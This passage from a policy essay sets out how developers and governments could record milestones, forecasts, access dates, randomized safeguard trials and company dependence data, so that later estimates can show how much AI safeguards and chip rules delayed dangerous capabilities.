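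Later estimates of these delays will be no better than the records they rely on. Developers and governments could record many of the kinds of information that historians of the Soviet bomb have had to reconstruct.

An estimate of the delay should begin with a precise milestone. "Dangerous capability" is as vague as "getting the bomb" was in the 1940s. A better milestone would be the date when a model first completes a particular simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts. Hong and colleagues set exact standards for success and partial success on each laboratory task. They later lowered the standard for the amount of virus, but did so before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported the change. A developer that redefines a threshold should likewise keep the old definition and say when it changed.

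Forecasters should make the baseline forecast before the measure takes effect, and should give the dates when they expect the milestone with the measure and without it. The CIA's forecasts gave only the date with the measure. Forecasters should also name what they expect to delay the project. If they predict that a chip rule will delay Moonshot by six months because it has no other source of chips, and Moonshot then finds one, readers will know which part of the forecast failed. Asking people with opposing interests separately for their forecasts would help.

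Access changes in stages, and each stage needs its own date. For an AI model these include:

- when the developer first found the ability in its own tests;
- when selected users got access, and when the public did;
- when the developer changed the safeguards, and when someone broke them;
- when an open-weight model first passed the same test.

Hong and colleagues recorded that participants received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, near the end of the trial. Without those dates, a reader might credit the newer models with results that came before them. Governments should likewise record the dates of each chip rule, including when they began to enforce it, and note which companies also lost access to American models at about the same time.

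Comparison groups are the hardest part of a study to add afterwards. In a trial of safeguards, researchers could randomly assign people to work on harmless tasks with the internet alone, with a safeguarded model, or with the same model without safeguards. The difference between the internet-only group and the unsafeguarded group is the uplift, and the difference between the two model groups is the delay that the safeguards cause. The trial would have to use easier tasks or last long enough for most people to finish, because it cannot measure the delay for people who are still working when it ends. Researchers would also need to repeat it with new models and include people with some training.

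Governments can't assign chips to companies at random, but they can record how much each company depended on overseas data centers and on distillation before November 2026. If companies that relied mainly on the data centers fall further behind than those that relied mainly on distillation, that would help separate the two causes. Companies have reason to keep those figures secret now and to remember them selectively later, so a government could ask an outside body to hold dated copies until publishing them does no harm.

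Some of the most important people will never appear in these records. A developer can count the accounts it bans, but it can't see whether their owners gave up, moved to an open-weight model or carried on without AI. If police later investigate an attempted attack, they could try to establish what the attackers asked for, when they got it, and what they were waiting for at the time.
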